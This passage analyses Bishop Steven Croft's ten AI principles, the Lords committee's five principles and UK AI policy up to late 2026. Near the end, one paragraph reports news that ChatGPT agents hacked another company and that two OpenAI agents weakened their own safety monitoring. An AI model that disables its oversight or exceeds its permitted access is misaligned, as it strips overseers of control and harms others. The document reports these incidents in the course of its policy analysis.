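The best evidence on this point is what Croft and Clement-Jones said on 25 May 2022, when the Lords debated a follow-up to the 2018 report in Parliament's Moses Room. According to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford speaks in a debate on artificial intelligence* (2022), Croft said it seemed appropriate there to mention that there were "originally 10 commandments", which had been "wisely whittled down by the committee". Clement-Jones had opened the debate and, while discussing commonly accepted ethical principles, paid tribute to Croft for "coming up with the idea in the first place".

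Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on role of AI* (2026) records that Clement-Jones went further on 5 June 2026, telling the Lords that Croft "proposed the ethical framework of five principles" that the committee adopted. This differs slightly from Croft's account, in which he started with ten and his colleagues made the cuts. Both accounts could be true if Croft brought a shortened list to a late meeting. Both men were also speaking years later, in a House where members habitually compliment one another.

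The accounts from 2018 do not credit Croft in particular. He wrote in April that "the Committee shaped five principles" towards the end of the inquiry, after listening to people from industry, universities and regulators. In November he said the AI Code responded to requests from across the sector. Giddens described the principles as a charter that "we" had laid out. But committee members usually present an agreed report as joint work, so this is weak evidence against Croft's authorship. The five principles probably came from his ten, and the chairman's testimony makes that more likely than the wording alone would.

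Neither man explained who drafted the ten principles or why particular ones were cut. Croft may have written them alone or with help from advisers or committee staff, and it is unclear whether the committee worked from the text he presented at the seminar. Clement-Jones mentioned "a fair few lively meetings" at which members decided what to make of the evidence, but not what they argued about. One guess is that the committee kept the principles that a company could sign and follow. That would explain why it dropped the one addressed to governments about research, but not why it kept the right to education, which Croft himself said was the government's job to provide.

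### Would the framework come from Christian Europe?

Croft also predicted in his commentary that a new ethical framework for AI would most likely come from Europe, and above all from the United Kingdom. He cited Europe's "strong foundation in Christian values" and in individual rights. He wrote that the framework would not come from Silicon Valley, which he said wanted as little regulation as possible, or from China, which he said took a different view of personal data. Church Times' *Artificial Intelligence needs ethics, says Bishop Croft* (2018) made this prediction its main point.

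The Select Committee also doubted that the United States or China would lead, but its case for Britain was secular. It cited the country's law firms, universities (including their humanities departments), financial technology companies, diplomatic experience and the BBC.

Croft's forecast about Europe was partly right. The EU's data protection regulation was about to take effect when he wrote, and in 2022 Clement-Jones told the Lords that British companies would need to conform to some extent to the EU's AI Act, because it would apply beyond the EU's borders. His claim about Britain looks weaker, because these binding rules came from the EU, which Britain was leaving. Croft also underrated the American companies as a source of principles, if not of regulation. IBM's three principles of 2017 covered transparency, training and education, and the augmentation of human labour, and each has a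 counterpart among his ten. By February 2020, according to Church Times (2020), he wanted the OECD's AI principles to become "our reference point". The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States and Japan.

The part about Christian values is harder to test. Christianity has certainly influenced European ideas about the worth of the individual, but a person can reach the same principles from premises that aren't Christian. Clement-Jones, who calls himself a liberal humanist, endorsed all five. In 2026 he said he would put the Pope's teaching on AI and human dignity in terms of liberal rights, but that "the substance is identical".

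### Is a voluntary code too weak?

The software entrepreneur Mike Lynch told the Select Committee that law and regulation were the only option. He said voluntary measures could not work because people had not agreed on what was acceptable and each would interpret the open questions differently. The investor Eileen Burbidge disagreed. She expected companies that had ethics boards and understood their own principles to attract more customers, which would give them a business reason to behave well.

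After publication, the law firm Hogan Lovells warned in a commentary on JD Supra (2018) that the companies that mattered most might refuse to sign a strict code from the Centre, while a code softened until everyone agreed could be "too flimsy to have any effect". The firm also asked how a body without legal powers of investigation could examine a company's private algorithm for discrimination. The threat of later legislation might make signatories follow the code, but the firm thought the government was unlikely to carry it out.

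Withdrawing a seal of approval would also punish only companies that had chosen to seek one. The committee itself criticised another voluntary scheme, AdChoices, which labelled targeted advertisements. It called AdChoices "largely ineffective" and warned against repeating it when it recommended that industry tell consumers about automated decisions.

The report said the AI Code would not have to work alone, because existing regulators would deal with AI in their own sectors. The members had heard good arguments for this approach. Jerry Fishenden, a specialist in digital government, pointed out that if the law covered only "AI" software, some suppliers would stop calling their products AI. Others thought a new regulator would overlap with many existing ones. Few of the witnesses who wanted immediate regulation could say clearly what it should contain. The members asked the government to look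 for gaps in the law, and recommended that the National Audit Office advise on whether regulators had enough resources.

Clement-Jones gave the regulators for finance, competition, data protection and communications as examples. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, was the obvious enforcer of the privacy principle, although she told the inquiry that her office's work on the new data law felt "a little like changing a tyre on a moving car". None of the four regulators was responsible for deciding whether an AI system serves the common good.

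## What became of the principles, 2018 to 2026

The AI Code could not go ahead without the government, which was still setting up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the body the Select Committee wanted to write the code. Ministers replied in June 2018 in the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018), but neither accepted nor rejected the code. They said that many of the ethical themes in this area were not "new or unique" and that the Centre would settle its programme after a public consultation. They repeated this answer almost word for word for all nine recommendations that involved the Centre.

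Other answers were more definite. Ministers agreed that a general AI law would be inappropriate at that stage. UK Research and Innovation, which distributes public research money, accepted that applicants should think about misuse but planned to rely on its existing review of grant proposals. The committee also asked how the government would tackle inequality caused by AI, and the government replied with three sentences about skills training and the Social Mobility Commission, which was looking for a new chair.

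Intelligibility met the most resistance. The committee had demanded full explanations of any decision that seriously affected someone's life. The health department objected that many of the most important medical uses, including diagnosis, would depend on deep learning, and that too much stress on transparency could deny patients good care. It preferred partial explanations such as counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the result. A patient might learn that the software would not have flagged her scan if a shadow had been two millimetres smaller. She would still not know why the size of the shadow mattered, but her doctor would have something to check. For the time being, ministers left it to each business to tell customers when AI was making decisions about them.

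When the Lords debated the 2018 report on 19 November, Lord Clement-Jones called the government's response a "mixed scorecard". In the speech, as published by Parallel Parliament, he credited the government with accepting that public trust depends on an ethical approach, and with starting work on bias and targeted messages. He found the education department defensive about skills shortages and the defence ministry's position on weapons "deeply worrying". He asked whether the Centre would have the resources to deliver a national ethical framework. Croft asked the government to affirm the five principles. In the text published by the Diocese of Oxford, he described the purpose of the AI Code as "not necessarily to regulate but to benchmark and encourage good practice".

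### Croft at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The next day the government named Croft to the Centre's board. The UK Government's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics* also lists Baroness Rock, who sat with him on the Select Committee; Kriti Sharma of Sage, who had given evidence to it; and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) records a fellow committee member telling the Lords that Croft and Rock would "keep the flame of our conclusions alive".

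The Centre's first two projects matched Croft's concerns. One was about how companies use data to shape what people see online, and the other about bias in algorithmic decisions. But the Centre's role was advisory, and the government kept its remit narrow. According to SCL's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response*, ministers rejected suggestions that it run large education campaigns because they thought other organisations were better placed to do so. That left the Centre with little to contribute to the principle on education.

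In 2020 the Liaison Committee, which oversees the other Lords committees, checked what had become of the 2018 recommendations. Croft and four other former members joined its hearing on 14 October. *Corrected oral evidence* (House of Lords Liaison Committee, 2020) lists Roger Taylor, who chaired the Centre, among the witnesses, so Croft and Rock sat with the panel that questioned the chairman of their own board.

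The Liaison Committee reported that December. According to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), its main message was that the government should stop deciding what the ethics were and work out how to instil them. The committee wanted the Centre to publish national standards, with one framework for developing AI and another for its use by policymakers and businesses. These standards were close to the AI Code that the Select Committee had requested more than two and a half years earlier.

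The government agreed to publish a national AI strategy but refused the Cabinet committee that the Lords wanted to oversee it. In May 2022 Clement-Jones complained that public bodies now had an ethics framework and a transparency standard for algorithms, but that nobody seemed to make them comply. In the same speech, published in Parallel Parliament, he recalled that the follow-up report had urged ministers to give the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation a basis in law. Instead, the Centre lost its board, on which Croft had served for three years. When he asked about this in 2023, the minister replied that the members' terms had ended that September and that the Centre would draw on expertise from across its parent department (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023). The minister mentioned no plan to appoint a new board.

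### Five different principles in 2023

In the 2022 debate, the minister, Lord Parkinson, said that the government was still considering whether it needed "a set of cross-cutting principles" for AI, four years after the Select Committee had proposed one.

The UK government published five principles of its own in March 2023, in a white paper (a statement of planned policy), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators were to apply them in their own sectors, at first without any new legal duty to do so.

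Fairness and transparency appear in both Croft's commandments and the white paper's principles, and "explainability" is close to what the Select Committee meant by intelligibility. Privacy is no longer a separate principle, although data protection law still covers it. The white paper has no principle on education, the common good or weapons, probably because its principles were instructions to regulators, who do not decide what schools teach or what the army buys.

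The government's list is more useful to the job applicant in Croft's example, whom biased software rejects without her knowledge. Accountability means somebody has to answer for the software, and contestability means she can challenge the result. Neither idea is in Croft's ten principles or the committee's five. But she would first have to discover that software had rejected her, and then she would need a regulator willing to act on these principles.

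Clement-Jones claims more influence for the committee's principles abroad. In June 2026 he told the Lords that they had found their way "in substance" into the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, as Church in Parliament records. The OECD's principles of 2019, on which the G20 drew, cover fairness, transparency and privacy but contain nothing on weapons. The OECD separately advises governments to prepare people for changes in work. The overlap is weak evidence of influence, because many lists from those years were alike. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), by Floridi and his colleague Josh Cowls, compared six prominent sets of AI principles, including the Lords' five, and found that nearly all the contents fitted under five headings: doing good, avoiding harm, human autonomy, justice and explicability. If six sets of principles were already largely alike by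 2018, the OECD could have reached similar conclusions without drawing on the Lords' principles.

### British law in late 2026

Britain still has no general AI law. Ministers rely on existing laws, such as those on data protection, product safety and employment, and on the regulators who enforce them. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill. Church in Parliament's *King’s Speech Debate* (2026) records complaints about this from several parties. Clement-Jones, whose committee had advised against a general AI law in 2018, now called for "binding comprehensive regulation". The minister, Baroness Smith of Malvern, replied that regulators already covered most AI systems at the point of use, and that the government had taken new powers over chatbots to deal with illegal content.

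The government's position softened a little in the autumn. A spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). That same week the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses, published a critical report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The problems it lists with existing protections include a lack of transparency, the difficulty of finding out what caused a harm, and the lack of an effective remedy, all of which would affect the rejected job applicant.

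In October ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would give them wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). But they intend to wait before introducing a dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would first use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safeguards.

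### From good practice to slowing down

Croft's own demands grew over these years. In May 2021 he spoke to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, and Diocese of Oxford's *Five key questions for public policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) summarises what he told it. He gave decision makers five questions to ask:

- What place does ethics have in developing and carrying out an AI strategy?
- Is there an adequate vision of what AI could do for the good of all?
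- Are the ethical answers given for new technologies consistent with society's wider ethics?
- How will society go on debating the consequences, both direct and indirect?
- What does AI mean for our humanity?

He also listed three myths: that ethics and innovation are alternatives, that the ethics is finished "when the rhetoric is right", and that ethics can be adequate without independent scrutiny. The last two apply to his own list. If they are myths, neither the ten principles nor the five could be enough, an objection critics of AI principles had been making since 2019.

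A year later, Croft went through the five principles one by one in the Lords and admitted that they were "not perfect, in hindsight". According to Church in Parliament, he thought the government had been weakest on education. He said parents needed help to bring up children in a digital world, workers needed to know their rights, and adults needed better access to new skills. In the same debate, Clement-Jones made a similar complaint about the scale of retraining. Croft was also firmer about law than in 2018, saying that AI's wealth and power would not be distributed fairly without national and international regulation.

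Croft returned to the principle on human labour, which the Select Committee had dropped, in a June 2026 debate on AI and society led by the Archbishop of Canterbury. He said that his diocese had invited 100 young people to its clergy conference, and that their most common worry about AI was its effect on their careers. He described people who send off hundreds of job applications and are turned down by AI, as he had imagined in April 2018. Quoting Pope Leo, he argued that work is part of human dignity and not merely a way to earn money. On this view, a generous income paid for by machines would not fully compensate someone for losing a job, and universal basic income, which Croft had suggested in January 2018, could be only part of an answer. He now asked for investment in entry-level jobs and for new public institutions comparable to the BBC.

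Lord Markham, a Conservative, answered that nobody a century ago could have imagined software engineers or sports psychologists, and that AI would create jobs just as hard to foresee. This is a fair point about the long run, but it is less help to a school leaver whose first job disappears before the new ones exist. Croft's complaint in July was about this problem of speed.

He made his last speech in the Lords that month, in a debate on technology and national sovereignty that Lords Whips (2026) listed for 23 July. The Diocese of Oxford's *Bishop's last speech in House of Lords* gives the full text. Croft argued that AI was developing too fast for public trust to grow, for institutions to adapt or for new jobs to replace old ones. He said this speed was not inevitable, because it came almost entirely from investors who needed very large returns very soon. He thought AI could serve the common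 good, "but only if Governments remain sovereign", and that only governments could slow its development, first by asserting their sovereignty individually and then by acting together.

This goes well beyond the ten principles, which include nothing about slowing AI down. The weak point is the assumption that governments would want to slow it. In May Croft himself had spoken of international competition to develop general AI, and a government that sees AI as a source of national power may use its sovereignty to speed up development. His call for countries to act together partly answers this, since each would have less to fear from slowing down if its rivals did the same. He did not specify what pace would be manageable. He wanted a clear standard by which Britain could judge each new development, but again left others to write it.

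### Autonomous weapons: from a definition to Geneva

Progress on Principle 9, which denies AI any autonomous power to hurt or destroy, stalled for years over definitions. When the Select Committee asked for a new British definition, the Ministry of Defence replied that it had "no plans to change" the old one. The Liaison Committee was still objecting to the definition in December 2020. By 2022 NATO had agreed on definitions of "autonomous" and "automated", but Clement-Jones told the Lords that there was still no comprehensive definition of lethal autonomous weapons, although armed forces had evidently used them in Libya. He added that Britain had firmly opposed legal limits in international talks.

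In that debate Croft said it was time for countries to agree, through the United Nations, on limits to the use of "killer robots of all kinds". His original principle was more ambitious because it said "never", whereas a treaty that sets limits could still permit some weapons.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, which may become the treaty Croft wanted, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

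### "A generation away and probably more"

In November 2018 Croft told the Lords that conscious machines, killer robots and general AI were "a generation away and probably more". His estimate for killer robots was doubtful even then, because he had written about automated sentry guns in South Korea the year before. His estimate for conscious machines is hard to judge because there is no agreed test for machine consciousness.

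Croft's view of general AI followed the evidence of Michael Wooldridge, who had told the Select Committee that it was not in sight. If a generation is about 25 years, Croft's forecast runs to the early 2040s and has not yet failed. But AI has advanced toward that point much faster than Wooldridge's evidence suggested. By late 2026 AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The same systems are still uneven. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

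Some forecasters would still agree with Croft. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050, assuming it happens this century. But the panel answered in April and May, before that wave of mathematical results.

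The forecast gave Croft a reason to concentrate on present dangers, and none of his ten principles is about keeping control of a very capable system. That gap has become important before general AI has clearly arrived. Christian Today's *Government must have ultimate control over AI, not tech companies, says bishop* covered his farewell speech alongside a recent case in which ChatGPT agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had hacked another company. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Principle 9 might cover the hack if "hurt" includes damage to a company, but it does not cover an agent that interferes with its own supervision without harming anyone.

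In May 2026, Croft returned to an old worry and asked ministers where the laws "binding development on superintelligent AI" were.

### Later commandments for AI

That same month Richard Murphy, the accountant who writes the blog Tax Research UK, reprinted the ten principles he had endorsed in 2018. He credited them to "the Bishop of Oxford" without naming Croft. His original link no longer worked. He still thought the list worth reflecting on, and he thought the same of a rival ten by one of his readers, who had sent them to the *Financial Times* and to his MP without success. Murphy wrote of both lists that "AI is not following these rules". The reader's list does deal with control, requiring that human authority prevail over what a machine produces and that AI remain a tool.

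Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for a short list of AI rules in *The Boston Globe*. His article, *AI Needs a Ten Commandments*, does not mention Croft. Reif argues that AI companies and legislators have produced long documents that few people read, so the public cannot tell when somebody has broken the rules. A short list, he argues, would let ordinary citizens object and be understood. He accepts that it could not replace technical safety work or regulation, but points out that in the Bible the commandments came before the detailed laws.

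Reif's five sample rules are that humanity keeps ultimate authority over AI, and that AI must not evade human oversight, deceive, cause harm or exploit the vulnerable. Four of them tell the machine what not to do, so they are closer in form to the Decalogue than Croft's principles, which are addressed to people. Reif wants only strict prohibitions that every country developing AI can accept. Six of Croft's ten would not qualify as prohibitions because they set aims, grant a right or give governments a task.

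Not all of Reif's own rules pass it either. People could usually recognise that an AI had evaded oversight once someone discovered what it had done. "Do not cause harm" is much less clear, because software that correctly refuses an applicant a loan harms her, but granting her a bad loan may harm her more.
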